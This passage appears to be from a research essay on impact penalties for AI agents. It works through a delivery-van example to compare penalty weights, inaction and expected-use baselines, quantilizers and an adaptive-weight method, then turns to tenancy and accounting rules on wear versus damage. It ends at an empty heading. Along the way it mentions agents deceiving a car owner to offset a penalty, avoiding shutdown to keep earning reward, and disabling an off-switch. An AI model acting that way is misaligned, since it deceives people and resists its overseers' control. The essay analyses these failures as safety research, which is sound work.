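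But the range can be empty. With $r = 10$ and $g = 9$, the agent leaves the car park for a careful trip only if $\beta$ is below 26.25, and prefers that trip to the careless one only if $\beta$ is above 29.1. The 42s cancel, so a workable weight exists only if $g/r$ is less than 13/16. More generally, if $F$ is the charge for the change that the job can't avoid and $D$ is the extra charge for the damage, the condition is

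$$\frac{g}{r} < \frac{D}{F}$$

This is harder to satisfy when a job needs more fuel, because $F$ rises and, as the earlier arithmetic showed, the charge for a dent falls. For a job of $n$ units, $D/F$ is $(21-n)/2n$. With $r = 10$ and $g = 2$, the range closes at 15 units, even though the values of the delivery and the time saved haven't changed.

The designer can set a larger reward $r$ for long jobs, which raises the upper limit, but this helps only if $g$ stays fixed. Reinforcement learners usually value speed because they discount later rewards, and in that case $g$, the gain from finishing early, is a fraction of $r$ and grows with it.

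A larger reward can also lead the agent to accept damage. If no careful route exists, the agent must choose between C and idling. With $r = 10$ and $g = 2$, it chooses C and dents the door at any weight below 17.4. Principals would differ on whether delivering the load is worth a dented door. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, guard against the extreme case by capping the task reward close to what the agent can achieve without much difficulty, so that no enormous gain can justify an enormous impact.

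The arithmetic also assumes that the penalty counts each unit of fuel once. If the agent instead receives the full penalty at every step under plain inaction, the total for trip A is 72/42, and a dent on arrival still adds only 13/42. Even with $g = 2$, the weight would then have to be both below 5.8 and above 6.5, so no weight works. The future-task formula uses plain inaction but largely avoids this repeated counting, because $w_T$ is small until the task ends. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty for the same trip would be about 16.6/42.

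### Charges that the reward does not cover

The bread problem is a simpler example of the same dependence on the weight. An agent has some wheat and must make white bread, so it can either grind the wheat, which is irreversible, or do nothing. With any of the usual penalties, it will grind the wheat if the weight is low enough and leave it alone if the weight is too high. A larger reward solves this completely, because in this example there is no careless way of grinding that the reward could encourage.

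Penalizing all change and relying on the task reward to outweigh the penalty doesn't solve the pink car case, in which the agent's task is to paint a car pink. When the owner sees the car, she will tell everyone online, which irreversibly alters many computers and memories. None of this would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so it all counts against the agent under a starting-state or inaction baseline. The agent has already collected its reward by the time the owner sees the car, so it can keep the reward and reduce the penalty by tricking her into not noticing the colour.

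This is a form of offsetting, and raising $r$ doesn't prevent it because the agent receives $r$ either way. Lindner and colleagues trace the problem to what designers leave out of the reward. The consequences of a task are often the reason for doing it, but a designer can't assign a value to every one of them, and those without a value count as zero. Fuel is easier to handle than the owner's reaction because the agent has to burn it before it can deliver, so a reward for delivery can outweigh the penalty for burning it.

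In some environments the penalty for acting at all is so large that the agent's best option is to do nothing. Lindner and colleagues call this an inaction incentive. They distinguish typical actions, such as moving, which are part of many different tasks, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. In a chaotic environment even a typical action can lead to a state very different from the baseline, perhaps with different weather. If the designer then lowers the penalty's weight until the agent moves, the penalty may be too weak to prevent a serious side effect. In the terms used for the van, $F$ is so large that $D/F$ is close to zero.

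Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work, points out that even a twitch of the thumb sends out gravitational ripples that eventually exert a tiny force on atoms across the galaxy. If the penalty counts the variables an action affects, every action incurs the maximum, and the penalty no longer influences which action the agent picks. The penalty for losing the starting state failed in the same way in the box world.

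Lindner and colleagues point out that greater capability makes this worse, because an agent with a better physics model foresees more of the differences its actions will make. A coarser description of the world helps somewhat. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using millions or billions of broad variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, chosen so that an agent couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them. Although their baseline is a world where nobody switched the AI on, they exclude the AI's own electricity consumption because it depends too directly on whether the AI is running. A whole county's consumption could stay on the list if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

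Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that a coarse description is always enough. If people can tell that the AI has done something, they may report and discuss it, which could affect economic policy or the future development of AI. Every useful action might then have a large impact, and no weight would let the agent be useful while keeping its impact low.

### Lowering the weight step by step

A designer can look for a workable weight by starting with one so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent does the task. Turner and colleagues suggest this for attainable utility preservation (AUP). In their crate world, low weights brought the side effect back, so a designer who starts high should find safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret the weight as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be wrong. With their scaling,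 the agent never reached the goal at weights above 1, so the search can start there.

Krakovna and colleagues used a similar rule in the future-task experiments. They tried eight weights between 0.3 and 1,000 and kept the highest at which the agent still earned the full task reward, or at least 90% of it for the neural-network version. Unlike the hidden safety score they used in 2018, this rule doesn't require knowing the side effect, so a designer could use it.

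For the van, the rule works if $g$ is small. The table shows what the agent does as the weight falls, with $r$ fixed at 10.

| Time saved by C ($g$) | A beats idling below | C beats idling below | A beats C above | Behaviour as β falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.3 | 17.4 | 6.5 | idle, then A, then C |
| 6 | 26.3 | 23.2 | 19.4 | idle, then A, then C |
| 9 | 26.3 | 27.5 | 29.1 | idle, then C |

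As the designer lowers the weight, the agent first leaves the car park for whichever trip offers more reward per unit of charge. This is the careful trip exactly when $g/r$ is below 13/16, which is also the condition for a workable weight to exist. A designer who lowered the weight smoothly and stopped at the first delivery would therefore find a workable weight whenever one existed.

Real searches move in steps, however. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a designer who takes a million steps through the range where the AI does nothing, and whose next step skips the safe range and lands in the dangerous one. The middle row of the table shows how this could happen. The workable weights there lie between 19.4 and 26.3, but the weights in the future-task experiments went from 30 to 10 with nothing in between. At 30 the van stays put, and at 10 it comes back with a dent. Lindner and colleagues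 make the same objection to any fixed step size and to the other common tuning procedures. Finer steps would fix the middle row but not the last, where the first delivery the designer sees is careless at any step size.

Lindner and colleagues also mention that the weight can be seen as a stand-in for a constraint. For some problems, maximizing reward minus a weighted penalty gives the same answer as maximizing reward with a limit on the penalty. The last row is an exception, because a hard limit of 20/42 on each trip's charge would permit A and forbid C whatever the value of $g$, and no weight achieves this. But to choose 20/42, the designer has to know that the job will use about 16/42, and charging for everything was attractive partly because it avoided that forecast.

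### Paying for as long as the task stays done

A second reply changes the reward instead of the weight. The designer can reward the agent at every step on which the task remains complete, rather than once on completion. In the vase world, the agent would earn reward for each step that the vase is intact and off the belt. Putting the vase back would end that reward, so the plain inaction baseline would no longer lead to offsetting. The agent would still have a reason to close a front door behind it, because an open door is not part of the finished task.

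In the van example, suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step on which the load stands delivered, starting with the step on which it arrives. It incurs the full inaction charge at every step, and the careless trip brings a one-off gain of 9. No weight works if the rewards last for ten steps, but any weight between about 1.5 and 2.2 works if they last for twenty. The agent is charged for the dent at every step but gains from the time saved only once, so carelessness becomes unprofitable if the agent stays long enough. The charge for fuel also recurs, and the reward has to exceed it for as long as the agent stays on duty.

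Lindner and colleagues have three objections to this kind of reward:

- The finished state can have side effects of its own, and a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent ignore them.
- Many tasks have no finished state. A courier's van earns its reward in pieces all day.
- An agent that is still earning after the job is done has a reason to avoid being switched off. In the example just given, switching the agent off after ten steps instead of twenty would cost it half its pay.

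### Calibrating the weight during use

The most recent reply is to let the weight change as the agent works. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, generalize AUP so that its penalty can use any numerical scores of an action, where the original used attainable values. In each state the agent takes the action with the highest $U - \lambda_t \Delta$. Here $U$ is how well the action serves the task, and $\Delta$ is the total gap between its scores and those of a designated baseline action. After each action the agent receives a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 for any harm done, and the weight changes by

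$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the average loss the designer will tolerate and $\eta$ is a step size. The weight rises after harm and drifts down otherwise.

They prove a bound on $L_m$, the average loss over the first $m$ actions. It holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary picks:

$$L_m \le \alpha + \frac{1}{m}\left(1 + \frac{\bar\lambda - \lambda_0}{\eta}\right)$$

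$\bar\lambda$ is the weight above which the agent always takes the baseline action. The second term shrinks over time, leaving $\alpha$. The proof assumes that the baseline action never causes any loss, that every other action has a positive $\Delta$, and that the starting weight $\lambda_0$ is at most one step above $\bar\lambda$. The guarantee relies on the inaction incentive, because a high enough weight makes the agent do nothing harmful.

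Overman and Bayati tested the method on two text-based adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels ethical violations such as stealing and deception. The games have no "do nothing" action, so the baseline was the available action with the fewest violations. In the first game, an agent with no penalty had a violation rate of 21.5%. Targets of 5%, 10% and 15% produced rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%. The agent scored about as well with the 15% target as it did without a penalty, but with the 5% target it scored little better than an agent that always took the baseline action. In the second game, a 10% target cut the violation rate from 30% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of the unpenalized reward.

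They also compared their method with fixed-weight AUP in a gridworld where an agent crosses land inhabited by eight species, which are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. When both agents caused harm on about 22.5% of steps, the one with the adjustable weight earned a reward of 70 and the one with the fixed weight earned 62. In one winter run of 70 steps, the fixed-weight agent stood still for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 cells, while the adjustable-weight agent visited 36. The adjustable-weight agent also harmed more animals, 55 against 19, but Overman and Bayati think the extra ground it covered justifies the added harm.

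The method removes the need to guess a weight, but it behaves oddly in the van example. Let the loss be 1 for a dent and 0 otherwise, with a target of 5%, and take the easy case where $g = 2$. The weight falls a little after every clean trip until it drops below the workable range and the agent dents the door. The weight then jumps back up. In the long run the agent dents the door on one trip in twenty, although a fixed weight of 10 would have prevented every dent. With $g = 9$ the agent also dents the door on one trip in twenty, but it stays in the car park on the other nineteen, so it meets the guarantee without ever making a careful delivery.

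A target of zero, with the weight starting at zero and a step size of 1, does better in the easy case. The agent dents the door seven times and then drives carefully from then on. With $g = 9$, it dents the door 28 times and then never leaves the car park. Overman and Bayati say that controlling a long-run rate is less suitable for very rare catastrophes, where even one is unacceptable.

They also acknowledge that in many real settings the true loss is available only occasionally, or comes from a judge who can be wrong. The van's judge has to know that a dent counts and eight units of fuel do not, so the method relies on someone who can already tell damage from normal use. If the loss also counted burned fuel, every delivery would be a violation, and an agent with a 5% violation target would make only one trip in twenty.

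## The case for measuring against expected use

A designer could build the distinction between damage and normal use into the baseline, instead of relying on a judge to tell them apart after each trip. The impact measure would then compare the actual van with one that had made the same delivery in the normal way and finished with 12 units of fuel and an intact door. The agent would lose reward only if it left the actual van worse off than that.

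Measuring impact against expected use is unusual. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the typical baseline in work on side effects as a scenario in which the agent takes no action. Some proposals have the agent act in the baseline, but researchers made most of these because doing nothing can be dangerous, not to keep the agent's fuel use from counting as impact.

### Baselines in which the agent does something

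Amodei and colleagues seem to have made the first suggestion of this kind in 2016. They first considered a comparison with a robot that stands still and moves nothing, but a robot that freezes while carrying a heavy box is not really passive. They instead proposed starting from a policy that the designer knows to be safe, even if it does the job rather badly, and looking for improvements to it.

Krakovna and colleagues' definitions allow this, because their inaction baseline can follow any baseline policy. They used the no-op policy in their experiments, but for the car on the bend they suggest a policy of following the road. Lindner and colleagues suggest using expert knowledge to design a safe policy, though they add that this can take a lot of time and isn't always feasible. They regard safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem.

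A designer could also train a deliberately simple agent to do the task in an unremarkable way and use it as the baseline policy, with its next action replacing the no-op in the stepwise inaction baseline. An AUP penalty would then measure how far the main agent departs from the simple one. This is close to what Amodei and colleagues had in mind, since the main agent would improve on a simple policy without straying too far from it.

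A person could also provide the baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* cites a 2021 blog post by Kosoy about an agent that can hand any decision over to a human. The reference value there is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. It is used to judge how well an agent performs rather than to penalize its impact, but the same idea applies to the van, where the baseline is the trip that the principal's usual driver would have made.

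The suggestion closest to expected use came from a forum discussion about what people mean when they call something impactful. Suppose that on a crowded bus, one stranger steps on a passenger's foot and another steals her wallet. To isolate the thief's effect on her, we can compare what happened with what would have happened if he had done nothing, or with what she expected him to do. Both comparisons give the same result because nobody expects a particular stranger to steal a wallet.

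Traffic shows the difference between measuring impact against inaction and measuring it against expected behavior. If every other driver did nothing from this moment on, the cars would crash and the road would jam, so measured against inaction, other drivers have an enormous effect on you just by continuing to drive. Measured against expected behavior, normal driving has roughly no impact, while a driver who passes out at the wheel has a large one. Comparing with drivers who never left their garages avoids the crashes, but then the baseline road is always empty, and the mere presence of other cars counts as an impact because it prevents you from driving at 120 mph.

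The main objection in that discussion was that an expectation is also a counterfactual. Somebody has to model how the world would have gone if it had unfolded as a person expected, which requires a lot of information from her, much of it subjective and hard to elicit. There may not be a fact about what she expected, since people who are surprised often feel that they should have seen it coming. The idea's defender accepted that there was no clear way to put it into code. It was meant to predict what people would call impactful, and the discussion left open whether it would make a good penalty.

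These objections are weaker for a van's fuel than for a person's expectations in general. The expected fuel use for a known route is a single number, and the principal can expect eight units without inner conflict. But none of the proposals above mentions consumption. They would exempt the fuel only because a baseline agent that drives has to burn some.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a related but more formal idea, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as an agent that starts from a base distribution over actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a human would be to take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one of those at random. If told to make money on the stock market, it would tend towards the better strategies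 that people use, and would be unlikely to find one that makes money by crashing the market.

The guarantee follows from how the random choice works. If $p(a)$ is an action's probability under the base distribution, its probability under the quantilizer is at most $p(a)/q$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, whether or not the designer has thought of it,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[c]$$

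A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of ordinary behaviour, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those with this kind of limit on cost. An agent that made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as usual would lose the guarantee, because that action might carry all of the hidden cost.

Suppose the principal's drivers dent the door on one trip in a hundred, and the agent's utility function rewards only speed. If careless trips are the fastest, the top tenth of trips contains all the dented ones, so a 0.1-quantilizer dents the door on one trip in ten, which is exactly the bound. A 0.01-quantilizer would dent it on every trip.

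The reasoning behind the bound resembles that behind an expected-use baseline. A designer may forget to list some failure, but is less likely to overlook a harmful mistake that people make all the time, so ordinary behaviour is a fair guide to what is tolerable. The guarantee assumes, however, that the forgotten effects are all harmful. If they can also be arbitrarily large benefits, only plain imitation of the base distribution keeps a guarantee, because a quantilizer might drop actions whose unnoticed benefits offset the harm done by others.

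The quantilizer's bound multiplies the ordinary level of harm or consumption, whereas an expected-use baseline subtracts it. Multiplying is useful for rare harms but nearly useless for routine consumption. If ordinary use is eight units of fuel, a tenfold bound allows 80, which is more than the 20 the tank holds. Subtracting shows exactly how much fuel use differs from the expected amount, but it requires a measure of the damage. Krakovna and colleagues note that quantilization helps prevent side effects but doesn't provide a way to quantify them.

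Another forum proposal turns the same ratio into a measure of impact. It starts with the distribution of plans people might use without an AI, such as policies for trading shares, and has the AI produce a new distribution. The AI's impact is the largest factor by which any plan has become more likely, measured in bits, so a doubling counts as one bit. An AI that discarded the unprofitable half of the trading policies would have an impact of one bit, which should be more than enough to get rich. By this measure, a normal delivery has hardly any impact, however much fuel it burns, because people's own deliveries burn the same amount.

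MIRI notes that a quantilizer depends heavily on the choice of base distribution, and that it behaves poorly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition is a problem partly because the increases in probability multiply. If the agent quantilizes each of the van's eight steps separately at $q = 0.1$, a whole trip can become up to $10^8$ times as likely as it was, which makes the bound worthless. Choosing the whole trip at once keeps the maximum factor at 10.

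A quantilizer also needs a source for its base distribution, and actions that are safe when humans take them may not be safe when a much more powerful agent does. The reference entry *Quantilization* presents the idea more as a theoretical tool than as a design anyone could build. A model trained to imitate human output might provide the distribution, but *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that selecting from its output uses a lot of resources to add only a little optimization, so a bigger model trained for longer would probably be more competitive.

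### The baseline and its charges

In the notation used for the other three baselines, let $\pi_c$ be a policy that performs the task in a normal, careful way, and let $T$ be the time at which the job ends. The expected-use baseline $s'_T$ is the state the world would be in at $T$ if the agent had followed $\pi_c$ from the start. The policy must be normal so that the baseline reflects how much the job usually consumes, and careful so that it excludes damage. A plain average of past trips would include some damage, because if drivers dented the door on one trip in a hundred, the baseline would contain a hundredth of a dent.

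The baseline also includes other people's actions, because the careful trip takes place in the same world as the real one. The principal still drives at weekends, and the person at the end of the conveyor belt still eats the sushi. The agent therefore has no more reason to interfere with these actions than it does under plain inaction.

The definition gives up the principle that a baseline should contain only what would have happened anyway. Whether this matters depends on what the penalty is for. An idle van is the right comparison for measuring everything the agent caused. But a side effect is a change the task did not require, so measuring side effects means subtracting the changes the task did require.

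The van example uses the same invented numbers and measures undiscounted, truncated RR once, at the end. In the baseline state, the van has 12 units and an intact door, and it can reach 26 of the 42 states. The penalty is the number of those 26 states that the actual van can't reach, divided by 42.

| Option | State at the end | Charge against the starting state | Charge against expected use |
|---|---|---|---|
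| Idle | 20 units, intact | 0 | 0 |
| A: use 8 units | 12 units, intact | 16/42 | 0 |
| B: use 14 units | 6 units, intact | 28/42 | 12/42 |
| C: use 8 units, dent the door | 12 units, dented | 29/42 | 13/42 |

This baseline lowers the measured impact of every trip by 16/42, so the gaps between the trips haven't changed. The dent still adds 13/42 to a careful trip, and six wasted units of fuel still add 12/42. If a baseline were only for ranking A, B and C, there would be no reason to prefer this one. It also doesn't help settle whether a dent is worse than six wasted units, since B and C are still 1/42 apart.

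The change is in the comparison with idling. As before, let the delivery be worth $r$ and the time saved by the careless trip be worth $g$. The careful trip now costs nothing, so the agent prefers it to idling whenever $r$ is positive, at any weight. The only remaining condition is that the dent costs more than the time it saves:

$$\beta > \frac{42g}{13}$$

Measuring against expected use removes the upper limit on $\beta$ that came from penalizing everything. With $r = 10$ and $g = 9$, no weight worked before, but any weight above about 29.1 now does. A designer who starts with a very high weight gets a careful delivery on the first attempt and doesn't need to lower the weight.

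Measuring against expected use helps most on long jobs. Under full charging with $r = 10$ and $g = 2$, no weight $\beta$ worked for jobs of 15 units or more. With an expected-use baseline, a dent on a job of $n$ units adds $(21-n)/42$. This amount still shrinks as the job gets longer, but a larger $\beta$ can make up for that because raising $\beta$ no longer discourages the delivery. Even a 20-unit job needs only a $\beta$ above 84. At $\beta = 100$, the agent would drive carefully on every job the tank allows, provided the baseline had the right fuel figure for each one.

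Measuring against expected use has two drawbacks: the agent loses its reason to take a 7-unit route, and it is more willing to accept damage at any given weight. Suppose there is no careful route and the agent must choose between C and idling, with $r = 10$, $g = 2$ and $\beta = 20$. Under full charging, the agent stays in the car park because the penalty for C is about 13.8 and the reward is 12. Measured against expected use, the penalty is about 6.2, so the agent sets off and dents the door. Preventing this requires a weight above 38.8. The designer can set one, but a weight carried over from an older penalty may be too low.

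### Offsetting, the pink car and the toy train

A baseline in which the task has been done could also help separate useful offsetting, such as closing the front door, from harmful offsetting, such as putting the rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues concluded that the field needs a new baseline that allows useful offsetting and prevents the harmful kind.

They suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. If the task is to reach a goal state, the task's consequences are whatever follows from that state in the graph. The baseline should keep the agent from interfering with those consequences and leave it free to undo anything else. They do not know how to extend this to tasks with no distinct goal state, where the agent earns reward bit by bit.

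An expected-use baseline would make much the same separation without a graph. A careful person who goes shopping closes the door behind them, so leaving it open departs from the baseline. A careful person who rescues a vase leaves it off the belt, so putting it back also departs from the baseline. The owner of the pink car sees the colour and tells everyone online in the baseline too, so the agent has nothing to gain by tricking her. Instead of a graph, the designer has to supply a policy that carries out the task. Nobody seems to have tested any of this in the gridworlds where the problems first appeared.

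A baseline that allows for consumption can remove a penalty that blocks a task, but it doesn't make up for a reward that omits the task. In the toy train world, including one used battery in the baseline would remove the penalty for fetching it, and the agent should succeed in the easy version at any penalty weight. In the hard version, the reward still leaves out the train, so the agent would neither lose nor gain anything by replacing the battery.

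### How to take the allowance off

Subtracting an allowance of 16/42 from the old penalty doesn't change what the agent chooses if the subtraction applies to every option, including idling. An agent that maximizes $U - \beta(d - c)$, where $U$ is its task reward and $c$ is a constant, chooses exactly as if it were maximizing $U - \beta d$, because $\beta c$ is the same whatever it does. Idling would get the same 16/42 allowance despite burning no fuel, so the careful trip would be no more attractive than before.

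The allowance only has an effect if the agent gets no credit for leaving it unused. In the table above, an idle van can reach more states than the baseline van, but it gets no credit for them because truncation counts the surplus as zero.

An absolute difference also penalises a surplus. The penalty for idling is then 16/42, more than the 13/42 for a dented door, and the penalty for the 7-unit route is 2/42 because the van ends with one unit too many. An agent that found this route would do best to burn the extra unit for nothing. If there is no careful route, the agent prefers denting the door to staying in the car park, however high the weight is. Raising $\beta$ strengthens this preference, since it adds more to the penalty for idling than to the penalty for the dent.

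So the expected-use baseline needs truncation, at least for consumption. But absolute differences were what kept the AUP agent from disabling its off-switch in the early tests. A designer who wanted both properties could use two baselines, measuring losses against expected use and gains against inaction:

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\Big[\max\big(R(e;s) - R(x;s),\,0\big) + \max\big(R(x;s) - R(n;s),\,0\big)\Big]$$

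Here $x$ is the actual state, $e$ is the state after expected use, and $n$ is the state after inaction. No trip leaves the van with more options than it would have if it stayed idle, so the second term is zero for every option in the table and the penalties don't change. An agent that disabled its off-switch would have options it would have lost under inaction, and the second term would penalize it for them. This combination is only a sketch, and it would still penalize any welcome improvement.

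The last way to take off the allowance is to add up all the losses against the starting state, subtract 16/42 from the total, and count anything below zero as zero. This gives exactly the charges in the table for idling and the three trips. It is also the natural reading of the "budget" of impact that Amodei and colleagues mentioned. But the charges differ when the agent can save on one thing and lose on another.

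Suppose a shortcut down a narrow alley needs only 2 units of fuel but always dents the door. The van ends with 18 units and a dented door, from which it can reach 19 states. Measured against the starting state, it has lost access to 23 of the 42 states, and the charge after the allowance is 7/42. Under the expected-use baseline, the charge is 13/42, because the baseline van can reach 13 states with an intact door and the actual van can reach none of them. The charge is lower under the total allowance because the six units of saved fuel offset nearly half of the charge for the dent.

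On a longer job, using fewer resources than expected can offset the entire penalty for damage. If the delivery normally takes 12 units, the total allowance is 24/42. An agent that uses 3 units and dents the door has lost exactly 24/42, so its penalty is zero. The penalty would be 9/42 if the baseline were the state left by a careful 12-unit trip.

The two versions differ only in where they apply the $\max$. RR applies it to each state before adding up, whereas a total allowance applies it only to the final sum, so a surplus in one place can cancel a loss in another. Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant had a version of this problem because it used a single figure for the mass of waste.

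AUP is in between. With one auxiliary goal per state it behaves like RR, but a goal such as selling the van and its fuel for as much as possible depends on both, so six saved units of fuel would offset part of the loss from the dent before the $\max$ is applied. An AUP penalty measured against expected use would therefore work best with narrow auxiliary goals. The random goals that worked well in the early experiments could leave some damage unpenalized.

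### From the start or from the previous step

So far, the comparison happens once, at the end of the job. If the agent is penalized at each step instead, the baseline can be a careful driver who set off from the same starting state, or one who takes over from the agent at each step. The second option corresponds to stepwise inaction, with careful driving in place of the no-op.

Let the van burn one unit per step, as before, so that the direct trip takes eight steps and the detour fourteen. The total charges are:

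| Trip | Careful driver from the start, gap charged at every step | Careful driver from the previous step | The same, with rollouts to the end of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 8 units | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: 14 units | 42/42 | 0 | 12/42 |
| C: dent on the last step | 13/42 | 13/42 | 13/42 |
| C: dent on the first step | 132/42 | 20/42 | 13/42 |

Branching from the start removes the penalty for necessary fuel use, but the penalty still depends on timing. A dent on the first step is still penalized ten times as heavily as one on arrival. The agent also has to keep to the careful driver's schedule. If it covered the route in four steps instead of eight, burning two units at each, it would finish with the same 12 units left as the baseline van but receive a penalty of 32/42 for burning fuel early.

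Branching from the previous step without rollouts has a worse fault: it does not penalize the detour at all, whereas stepwise inaction at least penalized every unit. The baseline restarts at each step from the agent's previous state, even if the agent got there by a wrong turn. A careful driver who took over in the middle of the detour would also burn one unit on the next step, so the agent never uses more than the baseline at any single step.

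Rollouts fix this if they simulate careful driving to the end of the job instead of a run of no-ops. A wrong turn that adds three units to the rest of the journey then incurs a penalty of 6/42 when the agent takes it, and nothing later. The penalties for the whole detour add up to 12/42, and a dent adds 13/42 whenever it happens. These totals match the end-of-trip figures, but each penalty is applied at the step that caused it. The model must include the van's position, which the two-property version left out.

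Lindner and colleagues give a separate reason to change the rollouts. If the simulated agent does nothing after its current action, an agent that jumps can't plan its landing, and the penalty reflects a fall that would never happen. They suggest rollouts that follow something other than inaction, such as the agent's current policy. The same problem arises with the car approaching a red light. If the rollouts follow a careful driver, who brakes at the light in both simulations, accelerating adds no penalty and running the light still incurs the full penalty.

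### A limit or a price

With expected use as the baseline, the designer still has to decide how to treat the excess. One option is to constrain the agent to plans whose impact is at most $R$ and have it choose the one with the highest utility. The other is a scaled penalty, where the agent maximizes utility minus impact divided by $R$, so $R$ is the reciprocal of the weight $\beta$. Under either option, raising $R$ can lead the agent to choose higher-impact plans. Quantilizers are closer to the constraint option. *Quantilization* lists a 2015 post by Taylor whose title describes them as maximizing expected utility "subject to a conservative cost constraint".

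A constraint and a penalty can lead to different plans. Under a constraint, every plan that offers more utility than all the plans with lower impact is the best choice at some value of $R$. Under a penalty, the agent moves from its current plan to whichever one offers the most extra utility per unit of extra impact as $R$ rises, so it can skip some of those plans. This is why the agent went straight from idling to the careless trip with full charging and $g = 9$. Measured against expected use, the careful trip has no impact, so it comes first under both a constraint and a penalty.

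Measuring against expected use also gives the designer more room for error when loosening $R$ bit by bit. The margin between the value that first produces acceptable behaviour and the value that first produces a disaster depends on how much more impact the disaster has. If every catastrophic plan had ten times the impact of the acceptable ones, the designer could loosen $R$ in fairly large steps. The dented trip has only 29/16 times the careful trip's impact when both are measured against the starting state, less than twice as much. The careful trip's impact is zero when measured against expected use, so the ratio has no upper bound.

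The constraint needs a forecast of fuel use whichever baseline the designer picks. The designer uses the forecast to set the limit when measuring against the starting state, or includes it in the baseline when measuring against expected use, in which case the limit can be zero. The two methods differ slightly because a limit of 25/42 on the total would also allow the shortcut that saves fuel and dents the door, whose total is 23/42. The matching limit against expected use is 9/42, and the shortcut exceeds it at 13/42.

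A limit of zero means that the van may not burn a ninth unit for any reason. A penalty is less strict. At $\beta = 10$, the penalty for the ninth unit is about 0.48, which a delivery worth 10 easily outweighs. But $\beta$ has no upper limit, and a designer who sets it to 1,000 more or less restores the constraint, because the penalty is then about 48 and an agent that foresees needing the ninth unit will stay in the car park.

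## The case that wear and damage differ in cause and value, not amount

An expected-use baseline separates wear from damage by amount. If a job normally takes eight units of fuel, the agent receives no penalty for the first eight, but the ninth lowers its reward. One objection is that amount is the wrong test, because whether a loss counts as damage depends on how it came about or how much somebody minds it, and a reference state contains neither piece of information. Landlords, leasing firms and accountants distinguished wear from damage long before impact penalties existed, and their rules only partly support the objection.

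### Rules for homes, vehicles and stock

Tenancy law distinguishes wear from damage mostly by cause. The Texas *Property Code* defines normal wear and tear as deterioration that results from the intended use of a home, including breakage that comes with age. It excludes deterioration from negligence, carelessness, accident or abuse by the tenant, the tenant's household or their guests. The definition does not specify how much deterioration is normal.

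The Texas Real Estate Research Center used this definition in a case about a failed air conditioner in a house sale. Under the contract, the buyer bore the risk of malfunctions from ordinary wear and tear, and the seller, once the repairs were complete, bore the risk of failures from any other cause. The Center concluded that nobody could finally settle who was responsible without knowing why the air conditioner had failed.

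English judges added a duty of upkeep. In a 1954 case, Lord Denning said that a tenant must take proper care of the place and must not damage it wilfully or negligently, but need not repair fair wear and tear. According to isurv's summary of the case, *Warren v Keen*, proper care includes small jobs such as turning off the water before going away for the winter and mending the electric light when it fuses. Lord Denning's rule became the accepted principle for every tenancy, according to *Understanding fair wear and tear*, guidance from mydeposits, a British scheme that protects tenants' deposits.

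The duty matters most when wear leads to further damage. Chua (1959), a law lecturer, reported a House of Lords ruling, *Regis v Dudley*, on a roof slate that falls off through wear and tear. The tenant isn't responsible for the slate, but ought to replace it before the rain gets in, and is liable for any water damage otherwise. English courts had taken the same view in 1928 and the opposite view in 1937, so they had changed position twice in thirty years on whether the exception for wear covers the damage that follows from it.

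A Canadian judgment in the Federal Courts Reports held that what counts as wear and tear depends on why the tenant leased the building and how it might be used. The same scuffs on a floor could therefore be ordinary wear in a warehouse but damage in a flat.

BVRLA, the trade body for British rental and leasing companies, separates wear from damage much as Europcar does, and traces damage to specific events such as an impact or a badly stowed load. According to its *Fair Wear & Tear Guide* for light commercial vehicles, members examining a returned van consider its age, mileage and use, and whether the driver looked after it. A high-mileage van is therefore allowed more wear, but a dent from hitting a gatepost still counts as damage.

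The Australian Department of Finance's *Fair Wear & Tear Guide Summary* (2019) also allows for mileage. Its descriptions apply to passenger cars that have travelled less than 100,000 kilometres, and it accepts more wear on cars that have gone further or done heavy work. But the guide separates wear from damage partly by amount. It counts one or two minor chips in the glass outside the driver's field of vision as fair wear, but not major chips, although a flying stone could have caused either.

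Accountants have a rule for waste that depends on amount alone. The IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 2 Inventories* excludes abnormal amounts of wasted materials or labour from the cost of the goods a company makes and treats them as an expense of the period, which implies that normal waste stays in the cost. To take invented figures, suppose a bakery usually loses 4 kg of flour in every 100 and one week loses 10. The usual 4 kg are part of the cost of the bread, and the other 6 are an expense, whether the extra flour was spilled or eaten by mice.

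This is very close to an expected-use baseline, and two of the standard's details correspond to problems that came up with the van. Companies may use "standard costs" that assume normal levels of materials and efficiency, but they must review them regularly and revise them if conditions change. They also usually compare stock with its selling value item by item, so that a gain on one item doesn't hide a loss on another. Truncating each state before adding up has the same purpose.

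Judges and leasing firms define damage by its cause, but an inspector who sees only the returned vehicle has to infer the cause from its condition, using evidence such as the size of a chip. The designer of an AI agent may have better evidence than the inspector, because a log of the agent's actions can show how each loss happened. The usual impact penalty does not use such a log.

### Two vans with 12 units left

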